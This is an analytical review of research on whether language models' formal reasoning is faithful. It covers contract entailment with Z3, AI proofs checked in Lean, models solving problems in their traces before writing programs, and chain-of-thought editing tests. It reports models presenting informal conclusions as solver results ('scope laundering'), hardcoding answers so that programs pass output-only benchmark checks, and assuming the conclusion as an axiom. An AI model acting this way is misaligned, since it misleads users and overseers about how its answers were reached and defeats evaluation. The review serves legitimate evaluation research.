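It isn't always clear what a faithful translation should contain. One FOLIO problem states that Beijing is in northern China and asks whether it is in southern China. The problem is labeled "Uncertain", but Kim and colleagues think the label should be "False". "False" follows only if we add the premise that no city is in both, which nobody would dispute but which isn't in the text. Contracts also leave many premises unstated, and some of those are open to dispute.

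### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, worked with ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract with a statement, and the label records whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. People with legal training wrote the original labels. Wang and colleagues relabelled several hundred examples by a strict logical test. If P is the passage and H the statement, then

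- P entails H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning that P can't be true while H is false;
- P contradicts H if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable;
- otherwise the pair is neutral.

The new test changed 109 labels, 71 of them from entailment to neutral. In one example, the passage allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the passage doesn't establish, though a lawyer might well accept the statement anyway.

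Wang and Gilpin stress in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (2026) that the original labels aren't errors. Lawyers are supposed to use background knowledge when they read contracts, so a conclusion can be legally sound even if it doesn't follow from the text alone.

The strict test is difficult to apply consistently. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a pair was entailed or neutral. The label on one of the paper's own examples also looks doubtful. The passage requires the recipient to return all tangible information and confirm that everything held electronically has been destroyed, and the paper labels it as contradicting the statement that the recipient may retain some confidential information. That label is correct only if all confidential information is either tangible or electronic, and what an employee remembers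 is neither. By the standard applied to the purpose of disclosure, this pair should be neutral.

#### Models alone and with Z3

Wang and colleagues then compared several ways of classifying the pairs. In the simplest, the model read the annotation guidelines and gave a label. In another, which they call LLM-based formal reasoning, the model translated the passage and the statement into logic and then gave the label itself, following a prompt that asked for the result of running the solver. In the third, Z3 actually ran on the model's translation. The percentages of correct labels were:

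| Model | Model alone | Model reads its own formulas | Z3 runs the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. Their results support this for Claude, Qwen and Llama, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better without formulas. In every case, Z3 scored lower than the model did when it read the formulas itself. Some of that gap comes from invalid programs rather than from logic. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid.

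Claude had no invalid programs in the end, so it gives the cleanest comparison between working alone and using Z3. It labelled neutral pairs as entailed in 20.3% of all examples when working alone and 3.9% with Z3. A model working alone tends to fill in missing assumptions without mentioning them, while Z3 uses only what is in the formulas. For most of the other models, Z3 made the opposite error, returning "neutral" for entailed pairs because the translation had left out something the proof needed.

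A second ICML 2026 workshop paper titled *Know Your Limits*, on the failure modes of autoformalization (automatic translation into formal logic), reports the same kind of comparison. It attributes the difficulty mainly to the lack of a clear boundary between valid inference and unjustified assumption, and less to hallucination. The annotators' disagreements are consistent with this explanation.

#### Answers that only appear to come from the solver

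When a model gave the label itself, it often answered "entailment" or "contradiction" for formulas on which Z3 returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, meaning that the model reasons informally and presents the result as if it came from the formal logic. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the invalid programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

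The prompt encouraged this by asking for a solver's result from a model that was not running a solver, so it would be unfair to treat every case as deception. The explanation can still mislead readers, because the formulas look like the basis for the label, but running Z3 on them gives a different one. The answers Claude gave this way were also more accurate than Z3's, so anyone choosing a system by its benchmark score would choose the one with the less faithful explanation.

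Z3 ensures that the label follows from the formulas, but the model may already have put its assumptions into them. The prompt required the models to write out the assumptions behind a contract as explicit axioms, which Z3 treats the same way as the contract's own words. For a clause that only obliges each party to return materials on request, one translation added unsupported axioms about permissions and about obligations that survive the agreement.

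Wang and Gilpin propose using neutral results by computing the smallest set of extra axioms that would change "neutral" to "entailment" or "contradiction". The system would then ask a lawyer whether contract law or the context supplies those axioms. For the clause about the purpose of disclosure, the lawyer would only need to check whether the agreement states that purpose. This division of work is sensible, but the system must restrict which axioms count. The smallest addition that makes a statement provable is often the statement itself, which is what GPT-5 added in 59 of the Lean runs.

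### When readers need to check only the statement

Translation is easier to check in mathematics, where a long proof often ends in a short, well-known statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, together with a Lean version. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) includes a talk abstract by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who finds the written proof not especially readable but states the conjecture in one sentence. The conjecture is that, for equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p), where p is a large enough constant, finding an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations is NP-hard even if some assignment satisfies 99% of them.

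To trust the result, an expert has to confirm that the Lean statement means this and that the definitions behind it, such as the one for NP-hardness, are right. Lean's kernel checks the proof steps. Readers of the logic problems had more to check, because the model invented the vocabulary for each problem and every premise had to be an axiom. In mathematics, Lean users can prohibit axioms beyond the standard ones, which prevents a model from assuming the conclusion as GPT-5 did. They also share Mathlib, a large library of definitions that many people have already examined.

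Checking that a Lean statement matches the intended problem is still a separate job from checking the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib then certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five physicists did similar work on OpenAI's proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists mathematically. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed the Lean code matched the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

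A valid Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem shows that the theorem is true, but not that the accompanying prose is correct or describes the proof Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorization fails at x = 0, where it gives −1 but the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the Lean version had compiled might think Lean had verified the original argument.

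Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, whereas the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds on a pressure term by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is secure, but a mathematician who wants to rely on the paper's own argument still has to check it by hand.

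## Models that solve the problem before writing the program

A model's prose and code can also differ on much smaller problems than Navier-Stokes. A reasoning model writes a long trace before it answers. When asked for a program that will find a conference schedule, it often works out the schedule in that trace first. Its program may then search for a schedule again, or only print the one the model already has.

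This was less of a worry in 2023, because Codex often couldn't predict what its own programs would return. Newer models can often solve the problem unaided. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, which Rikhil Amonkar of Drexel University and colleagues released in November 2026, measures how often models solve the problem before writing a program, and how much of the answer ends up in the program.

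### Solver-like behaviour

Amonkar's group calls text in a trace solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns of the problem at hand, since that is the solver's job. For the conference schedule, "C can't go first and B has to follow A, so A is first; put B second and C third" is solver-like. "I need three different whole numbers from 1 to 3" is not, because it only designs the program. Wondering whether "before" means "immediately before" doesn't count either, unless the model decides by solving the problem under each reading. (The group's own toy problem is the same puzzle with people in chairs: Ann sits to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1.)

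The labelling scheme covers the trace, the program and the program's output. The trace labels record how much of the text is solver-like and whether it reaches a complete answer, a partial one or none. The program label records how much of that answer the program copies instead of computing. Scripts check whether the output matches the trace's answer and whether that answer is correct.

There are four program labels. Suppose the model has already settled on ABC in its trace:

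| Kind of program | What the model might write for the schedule | What running it still decides | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | `print("ABC")` | Nothing | 47 |
| Partly fixed | The organiser's constraints, plus slot(B) = 2 | The slots for A and C | 88 |
| Steered | The organiser's constraints, with B listed before C so that the search reaches ABC first | Everything, but the model has arranged which valid schedule comes first | 28 |
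| Independent | The organiser's constraints | Everything | 1,628 |

The earlier check on "B had to be second" doesn't work on the partly fixed program. The program already contains slot(B) = 2, so adding slot(B) ≠ 2 makes it unsatisfiable, which seems to confirm the false claim.

Steered and independent programs can be identical. Listing B before C is natural, so a program that does this counts as steered only if the trace shows that the model chose the order to reproduce its own answer. Similarly, a value in a partly fixed program counts as inherited only if the model had to solve for it, so a restriction taken from the question doesn't count.

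The real examples come from Meeting Planning, a dataset of problems about visiting friends around a city. In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B worked out that the visitor should leave at 10:58, travel for 17 minutes and meet Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. Its program just listed four sentences giving that itinerary and printed them. In a partly fixed program, the same model had Python add a seven-minute journey to a 9:00 start, but only for the one itinerary the model had already chosen. Qwen3.8-27B wrote a steered program that searched every possible departure and meeting time, but used a tie-break that the model had picked in its trace to match the expected answer. All three programs passed the benchmark's check.

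In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) had already found that GPT-4o often hardcoded answers, writing code that just stated them. They added a script that checks programs for loops, searches and permutations. Such a script should flag `print("ABC")` but not a steered program, which contains a full search.

### How the study worked

The group had first noticed this habit in an earlier project, *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025). They labelled 160 traces by hand and found that fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about writing code. They suggested that models learn in training to reason towards a solution, and keep doing so even when the task is only to formalize.

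The 2026 study used 100 problems from each of four datasets: Meeting Planning, Calendar Scheduling (finding a meeting time that suits everyone), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles), and BlocksWorld (finding a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks). The models wrote either Python or a declarative language, PDDL for BlocksWorld and Z3 for the rest.

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B attempted every problem in both languages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used only one language per dataset, because the model behind DeepSeek's interface changed during the study. These runs produced 2,000 traces with their programs. The Python and Z3 prompts told the model to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

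A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, judged each paragraph of the traces and then the programs. One of the researchers labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 103. The evidence for the program labels is weaker. A human agreed with 38 of 40, but had seen the judge's reasons first, and the only blind comparison covered 20 programs and used labels from another model.

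### Most traces contain an answer that the program doesn't use

Solver-like text appeared in 85% of the traces and made up 24% of all reasoning tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It included a complete answer in 77% of the traces. DeepSeek's traces averaged 26,572 tokens, of which 6,123 were solver-like.

The amount often rose with problem size. On Meeting Planning, it went from 3,873 tokens per trace for the smallest third of the problems to 10,971 for the largest third. This is the opposite of what should happen, because a solver should save the most work on large problems.

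Models showed more of this behaviour when writing Python than when writing in declarative languages. On Meeting Planning, about 38% of the average trace was solver-like when GPT-OSS and Qwen wrote Python, and 18% when they wrote for Z3. Z3 searches for the order of visits itself, whereas a Python program has to include that search. This fits Ye and colleagues' argument that declarative programs leave the model less to plan. The gap was also large on BlocksWorld, but the PDDL prompt there supplied part of the formalization, so the gap may not be due to the language alone.

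The extra work made no detectable difference to accuracy. When the group compared traces for the same problem, an increase of ten percentage points in solver-like text was associated with a 0.7-point rise in accuracy (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2). But programs crashed 25% of the time after traces with no solver-like text and 12% of the time after traces with some, so working through the problem may help a model write code that runs.

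Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 copied some or all of the answer from the trace. GPT-OSS wrote all 47 of the programs with hardcoded answers, 40 of them for Meeting Planning in Python. Hardcoding, the worst form of the problem, may therefore be specific to one model, although DeepSeek-R1 also hardcoded answers in the 2025 study. The labels don't cover programs that failed to run, including 71 of the 100 that Qwen wrote for Meeting Planning in Z3.

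Models that call tools in a loop seem to do something similar. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that models often use a tool to confirm what they have already worked out. Most of the models tested wrote their longest stretch of reasoning in the first step, and the researchers attribute this largely to this habit.

### When the trace's answer is wrong

A hardcoded program is correct only if the trace's answer is correct. When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs gave a correct answer, compared with 1 of 13 partly fixed programs, 32% of 84 independent programs, and both steered programs. A steered search must still satisfy the program's constraints, so it can't return the trace's answer if that answer violates one of them.

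But 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The group points out that a program can contain the same error as the trace without copying any value from it, though the judge may also have missed subtler copying.

A shared misreading could easily produce this result. Suppose speaker B asks for the last slot, which makes ACB the only valid schedule. A model that reads "before" as "immediately before" will conclude in its trace that no schedule is possible, because A would have to be second and C first. If it then writes a program that faithfully encodes the same reading, Z3 will return "unsatisfiable". The trace and the solver will agree on an answer that is wrong for the problem the organiser posed. Their agreement therefore gives some protection against search errors but very little against a bad formalization.

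The figure of 84 is somewhat uncertain because on Meeting Planning the judge sometimes combined two tentative itineraries into one answer. A few of the "wrong" answers may therefore not be what the model concluded.

A benchmark that checks only outputs does not detect any of this. When the answer in the trace was correct, each of the four kinds of program was correct at least 93% of the time, and all 26 hardcoded programs in that group passed.

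### What the trace explains

The program `print("ABC")` meets the guarantee of Faithful Chain-of-Thought only trivially, as "answer = 280" did. The model chose ABC in the trace, so anyone who wants the reason has to look there, and the trace may not be faithful. Telling the organiser that the schedule "came from running a Python program" would be true but badly misleading.

With an independent program, the solver-like part of the trace describes a computation that didn't produce the output. The model may have put A first by ruling out B and C, whereas the search tried A in slot 1 and found that it worked. Both methods give ABC, but the answer the organiser received came only from the search.

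Models usually solve the problem before writing the program. In the 1,174 cases where an independent program could be compared with a complete answer in the trace, the two matched 1,027 times (88%). A reader who checks the trace against the output will usually find that they agree, and may well conclude that the trace explains the output.

By Jia and colleagues' definitions, such a trace looks sufficient and complete, but it isn't necessary. If the model had written ACB in its trace, followed by the same independent program, the output would still have been ABC.

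That criticism applies only to the solver-like text. The parts of the trace where the model interprets the question and chooses variables shape the program, and therefore the output. Even when the worked solution explains nothing, these parts can faithfully describe how the model formalized the problem.

The two parts are sometimes hard to separate. In one Calendar Scheduling problem, Emily, Melissa and Frank need to meet for half an hour on Monday, and Frank doesn't want to meet after 9:30. GPT-OSS found that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only free slot. It then went back to what Frank's preference meant, cited its earlier result of 9:00 to 9:30, and required the meeting to end by 9:30 "to be safe".

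The judge labelled this program independent, because interpreting a preference counts as reading the question. Yet the answer seems to have influenced which constraint the model wrote. The choice of constraint made no difference here, because Melissa is busy from 9:30 and the meeting has to start at 9:00 even if Frank only meant that it should start by 9:30. If Melissa's calendar were different, that choice could have determined the answer.

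Amonkar's group identified inheritance by comparing texts. A direct intervention test would be to change the answer in a trace, have the model write the program again and check whether the program changed. The group didn't do this, but it tried to stop the models from solving the problem, which tests whether they need to solve it before writing the program.

### Warnings, batching and placeholders

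The simplest remedy was to warn the model in the prompt, either not to work out the answer and then print it, or not to put the given values into arithmetic before writing code. Both warnings used a word problem about wages to illustrate the difference. The solver-like share of the average trace fell from 20% to between 14% and 15%, and accuracy didn't change.

The warnings were much better at preventing hardcoding. The number of hardcoded programs GPT-OSS wrote for Meeting Planning fell from 40 to 0 with one warning and to 1 with the other, while the number of independent programs rose from 42 out of 100 to 76 and 81. The group stresses that some of the new programs still followed an order of visits chosen in the trace, which understates the improvement.

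With batching, the model received five problems at once and had to write a separate program for each. This was meant to discourage solving in the trace, since the model could design the formalization once but would need five times the work to solve every problem. Solver-like tokens per problem fell by 62%, but total reasoning fell by 61%, so the solver-like share barely changed. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points overall and by 15 to 26 points on ZebraLogic.

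The group got far better results by replacing every value in the problem with a placeholder name. A calendar problem might then read "Person2 has meetings on Day1 during T3 to T2, T4 to T6". The numbers in the names are shuffled, so T2 can be later than T3. The model writes a program with these names, and the program receives a table of the real people, days and times only when it runs.

| Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, GPT-OSS and Qwen | Original problem | With placeholders |
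|---|---|---|
| Solver-like tokens per problem | 2,820 | 78 |
| Traces with any solver-like text | 94% | 15% |

That is a 97% cut in solver-like tokens, compared with 32% and 18% for the two warnings on the same problems. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points (confidence interval −0.5 to 5.9), so there is no sign that the models needed to solve these problems to formalize them.

Placeholders work because they withhold the information the model would need to solve the problem. The model can record that Person2 is busy from T3 to T2, but without the actual times it can't tell whether a half-hour meeting fits before T4. It therefore can't work out the answer first and write a program that just prints it. With placeholders, GPT-OSS's accuracy on Meeting Planning in Python rose from 66% to 82%. In 13 of the 28 problems that placeholders fixed, the original program had taken its answer from the trace.

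With placeholders, the trace no longer contains a worked solution that a reader could mistake for the solver's, though it can still describe how the model turned the question into a program. The program can still be wrong, since a model can misread "before" just as easily when the talks are called Talk1 and Talk2.

Some models also produced more reasoning. Qwen's grew by 54% per problem, and more than tripled on Calendar Scheduling. In the longest of these traces that the group read, the extra text was about making the program handle values the model couldn't see, such as a meeting that ends at midnight. GPT-OSS's reasoning shrank by 31%.

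#### Where placeholders don't help

Placeholders work only when a problem's values can be separated from its structure. The group used them only for the two scheduling datasets and left out ZebraLogic and BlocksWorld. The separation is difficult in the conference schedule, because renaming the talks still leaves the model with all it needs to find a valid order: there are three talks, the first comes before the second, and the third doesn't go first.

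Someone also has to replace the values before the model sees the question. This is easy in a benchmark whose problems all follow the same format, but harder in an email where an organiser mentions, halfway through a paragraph, that one speaker's train arrives at noon.

Earlier projects had used related ideas. The method in *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning* (2024) trains models to write reasoning chains with placeholders such as y1 and y2, which tools later replace with their results. *AbstRaL* (2025) is closer to what Amonkar's group did, because it replaces the values in a maths question with symbols before the model reasons about it. Either a pattern-matching script or a language model can make the replacement. A language model could handle the organiser's email, but it could also leave out the train, and the model that writes the program could not detect the omission.

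### Models that hide their traces

The group could study only models that return their complete traces, which excludes most of the leading ones. Anthropic's *Thinking* page, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest models omit it by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide also offers a summary instead of the raw reasoning. We therefore don't know how often these models solve a problem before formalizing it, since a summary could easily leave out the paragraph in which the model arrived at ABC.

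Developers using these models can still inspect the program. Hardcoding is usually obvious, and comparing the program with the question can reveal an extra constraint such as slot(B) = 2. Steering is much harder to detect because the evidence is in the trace. Where placeholders are practical, they should prevent hardcoding in closed models too, since a hidden trace can't contain times that the model never received, but the group tested placeholders only on GPT-OSS and Qwen.

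## Editing the checklist to see whether the decision follows

Since 2023, researchers have been editing ordinary chains of thought to test what Jia and colleagues call necessity, though Amonkar's group didn't edit any traces. An edit is easier to interpret when the model has written an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, query or execution trace, before making its decision.

### Cutting and corrupting free-form reasoning

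In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they had a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning was probably post-hoc.

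The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, the algebra benchmark. A smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the large one on seven of the eight tasks, presumably because the large model could more often answer without reasoning.

A question about TV ownership shows why such tests are hard to score. In it, 30% of a population owns a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find what share of the whole population has at least four, which is 7.2%. After an edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. The edit changed the model's answer, but nobody could have said in advance which option it should choose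 instead.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because other text may still state the original conclusion. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, replaced the last third of worked solutions to GSM8K problems with wrong steps, and the accuracy of a small Qwen model fell by 76 points. When the solutions no longer ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the test had mostly measured where the answer was written. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a related problem with agents. Changing a stated fact in an agent's finished reasoning almost never changed whether the agent moved a file, but the edit left the rest of its plan in place.

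In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted whole arguments for wrong answers into the reasoning of 12 open models. An output passed only if the insertion changed something and the model's answer either agreed with its reasoning or came with an explanation of why it didn't. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer disagreed. Another language model judged which answer each piece of text supported.

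### One right answer for every edit

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into the decision. Any edit to the structure therefore has exactly one correct decision.

| Dataset | What the model writes | The fixed rule | A typical edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, grading chemistry answers | True or False for each item in a rubric | Add up the items | Flip an item |
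| AVeriTeC, checking claims | True or False for up to seven questions about the claim | Turn the answers into "Supported" or "Refuted" | Flip the answers |
| TabFact, checking statements about a table | A query over the table | Run the query | Change a column or an operator |
| CRUXEval, predicting what a Python function returns | The value of each variable, line by line | Work out the return value from those values | Change a value |

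Suppose a rubric for the question "Why does ice float?" gives 3 points for stating that ice is less dense than water, 2 for mentioning hydrogen bonds and 1 for a diagram. For one student's answer, the model marks these items True, True and False and gives 5 points, which matches the checklist. The researchers then change the second item to False and ask the same model for the grade again, with the student's answer still in view. The checklist now implies 3 points. If the model still gives 5, the edited item didn't affect the grade.

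(The weights here are invented. Somov and colleagues describe RiceChem's items as weighted, but their prompt simply defines the grade as the number of items marked True.)

Let m be the structure the model wrote, y its decision, and C the fixed rule. An asterisk marks the edited structure and the decision the model makes after reading it. The scores are then:

- **Self-consistency:** the share of cases in which y = C(m).
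- **Strong faithfulness:** the share in which y = C(m) and also y* = C(m*).
- **The gap:** self-consistency minus strong faithfulness.

If a model grades 100 answers, matches its own checklist on 80 and follows the edited checklist on 50 of those, it scores 0.80 and 0.50, a gap of 0.30.

Somov and colleagues corrected the structure if the model had got it wrong and corrupted it if the model had got it right. In both cases they placed the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to add the final grade or verdict. This leaves the model no room to write that the checklist contradicts the student's answer.

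### How often the decision followed

The study covers 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The average gap was about 18 points on RiceChem and somewhat larger on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. It was smaller on TabFact, but only because most models rarely matched their own queries even before the edit. Gemma-2 2B, for example, had a gap of 2 points there because it scored 0.04 before the edit and 0.02 on the strong measure.

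Somov and colleagues conclude that intermediate structures influence decisions without reliably determining them. The gap alone is weak evidence for this. The strong score adds a condition to self-consistency, so the gap can't be negative, and ordinary mistakes will make it positive. A grader who always used the checklist but added it up wrongly 20% of the time, at random, would be self-consistent in 80% of cases and get both sums right in 64%. The gap would be 16 points even though the checklist determined every grade. Applying this calculation to each model's self-consistency on RiceChem gives an expected average gap of 19 points, about the same as the actual gap. On AVeriTeC, the expected gap is 16 points and the actual gap is 24.

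It is more informative to compare how often the decision matched the structure before and after the edit. These are the percentages for five Qwen-3 models, whose names give the number of parameters in billions:

| Model | RiceChem, before | RiceChem, after | AVeriTeC, before | AVeriTeC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 44 | 26 | 77 | 73 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 92 | 74 | 84 | 78 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63 | 71 | 72 | 41 |
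| Qwen-3 14B | 82 | 77 | 86 | 57 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85 | 86 | 85 | 60 |

On RiceChem, the three larger models followed edited checklists about as well as their own. On AVeriTeC, their verdicts matched their own checklists well but often differed from what the edited checklists implied.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did the same thing on CRUXEval, where its decisions matched its own trace in 74% of cases and the edited trace in only 16%. One CRUXEval function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace gives y = 4 and the answer is 8. If the edit changes y to 7, the expected answer becomes 14. A model that ignores the trace and reads the code will still answer 8, which is what the function returns. Qwen3-235B was the most accurate of the 12 models at this task before any edit, so it may well have been reading the code and ignoring the trace.

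Its results on AVeriTeC are harder to use. The model's accuracy there was 40% under the standard prompt and close to zero under stronger ones. Guessing between two verdicts should be right about half the time, so many of the model's replies were probably in a format that the scoring script couldn't read.

#### Correcting and corrupting edits

A teacher who corrects a mistake in a model's checklist would want the grade to change accordingly. But Somov and colleagues compared eight of the models on three datasets and found that models were often more likely to follow a corrupted structure than a corrected one. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and smallest on AVeriTeC. Falcon models showed it on every dataset, while Llama models showed no consistent difference in either direction.

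The comparison is somewhat biased against corrections, because they apply only to cases the model got wrong, which are probably harder. A correction may also change several items at once.

Somov and colleagues describe one correction as a success, but it fails the strong test because the original grade didn't match the original checklist. Qwen-3 8B marked four items True and gave a grade of 6. They describe that checklist as supporting a 6, but by the rule in the prompt it supports a 4. After the researchers supplied the correct checklist, which has two True items, the model followed it and gave a grade of 2. It's impossible to tell from the original grade whether the model miscounted or judged the student's answer directly.

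### Passing the checklist to a tool

To separate arithmetic from faithfulness, Somov and colleagues had external tools, which were very simple solvers, apply the rule. After filling in the RiceChem checklist, the model had to call a tool named calculate_score with a list such as [True, True, False]. The tool added up the items, and its output became the grade. For TabFact, the model passed its query to a tool that ran it.

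Across eight models and three datasets, the gap fell below 0.03 in most cases. It was at most 0.03 for every model on AVeriTeC and at most 0.04 on TabFact. The exceptions were small models on RiceChem, where Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B one of 0.18. These small models had trouble turning a checklist into a correct list of values. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had gaps of 0.02 or less.

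The size of this improvement is less certain. The tool comparison uses a baseline gap of 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B on AVeriTeC, but the results covering all 12 models give 0.17 for the same gap. Either way, the gaps that remained with the tool are small.

Somov and colleagues take the result as confirmation that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule, not from bypassing the structure. But the gap would shrink whichever problem had caused it, because a model that calls the tool doesn't have to add up the items and can't write its own grade.

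Adding the tool also changes the definition of the decision, y, from what the model writes to what the tool returns, so a model passes if it copies the structure into the call. It can pass even with some copying errors, because the score compares results rather than lists. For example, swapping a True and a False in the RiceChem list leaves the total unchanged.

As with Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the guarantee doesn't cover how the model filled in the checklist. A model that first chose a score of 5 and then marked enough items True to reach it would still get a perfect score on this test, because the tool would return 5 for the original checklist and the new total after an edit.

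The experiment also has no reporting step. The prompt required the model to stop after the tool call, so it never read or explained the grade. In most working systems the model reads the result but may not accept it. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) tested four models on four difficult datasets. In every combination, at least 15% of the errors came from the model keeping its own wrong reasoning when the tool was right. Models also accept wrong results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), GPT models adopted a code tool's corrupted output on 49% to 60% of the questions they could answer correctly without the tool.

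#### Lower accuracy with the tool

When the tool made the decision, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. On RiceChem it rose only from 28% to 29%. The tool correctly added up every list it received, but about seven in ten RiceChem grades were still wrong, so the models must have been marking the wrong items.

Falcon-3 7B is an extreme case. It judged 86% of the TabFact statements correctly when it just read the table, 56% when it had to write a query before giving a verdict, and 20% when the tool ran the query. That last score is worse than guessing between true and false, so many of the queries probably failed to run. The tool made the verdict depend on the query, whereas without it the model could write a bad query and still reach a correct verdict by looking at the table.

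### Miscalculation or bypass

The evidence that models had trouble calculating is strongest on RiceChem. Random calculation errors would produce a gap of about the observed size, and the larger Qwen models followed edited checklists much better than the smallest one did. There is also little sign on TabFact that models ignored the edits. Most models' decisions matched the edited query more often than the model's own query, and for Qwen-3 4B the match rate rose from 29% on its own queries to 59% on the edited ones. This would be surprising if the models were deciding from the table alone, although it may only mean that the edited queries were easier to run.

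Bypass fits the AVeriTeC and CRUXEval results better. A model that can summarise seven yes-or-no answers before an edit should be able to do so afterwards, but the larger Qwen models often didn't. Models can also judge most AVeriTeC claims without a checklist. The 11 models tested both ways averaged 82% without one and 61% with one, so bypassing the checklist could improve their answers. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a similar pattern with faulty tools. Models often correct a tool's output without saying so when they can recompute it, and trust it almost completely when they can't.

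The AVeriTeC instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't state the rule for combining the answers. If one answer is "no" and three are "yes", the model has to infer the verdict from the worked examples. Some of the mismatches may therefore occur because the model inferred a rule other than the intended one.

#### Telling the model to trust the checklist

Somov and colleagues also tried stronger prompts. One warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to follow the structure if it conflicted with the original input. Another called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model that it would be judged only on its compliance.

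The more forceful prompt made little difference on average. Across the 12 models, it raised the strong score from 0.46 to 0.48 on RiceChem and from 0.46 to 0.51 on AVeriTeC, and left it nearly unchanged on TabFact. Somov and colleagues conclude that the main problem was applying the rule, not uncertainty about which source to trust.

On AVeriTeC, the instruction to obey the checklist changed some models' scores much more than the averages suggest. Qwen-3 32B's strong score rose from 0.50 to 0.76, Qwen-3 14B's from 0.46 to 0.65 and Llama-3.1 70B's from 0.59 to 0.75. Qwen-3 32B matched the edited checklist 84% of the time, as often as it had matched its own. The instruction can't make a model better at combining the answers, so these models must already have been able to apply the rule but had been giving more weight to the claim and the evidence. Other models got worse, including Qwen-3 8B,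 which fell from 0.31 to 0.21.

The models probably did not notice the tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models, which detected edits to their reasoning only slightly better than chance when warned that someone might have made them, and no better than chance without a warning. But a checklist that contradicts the evidence printed above it is easier to doubt than a reasoning trace with a missing step, and a model can doubt the checklist without suspecting an edit.

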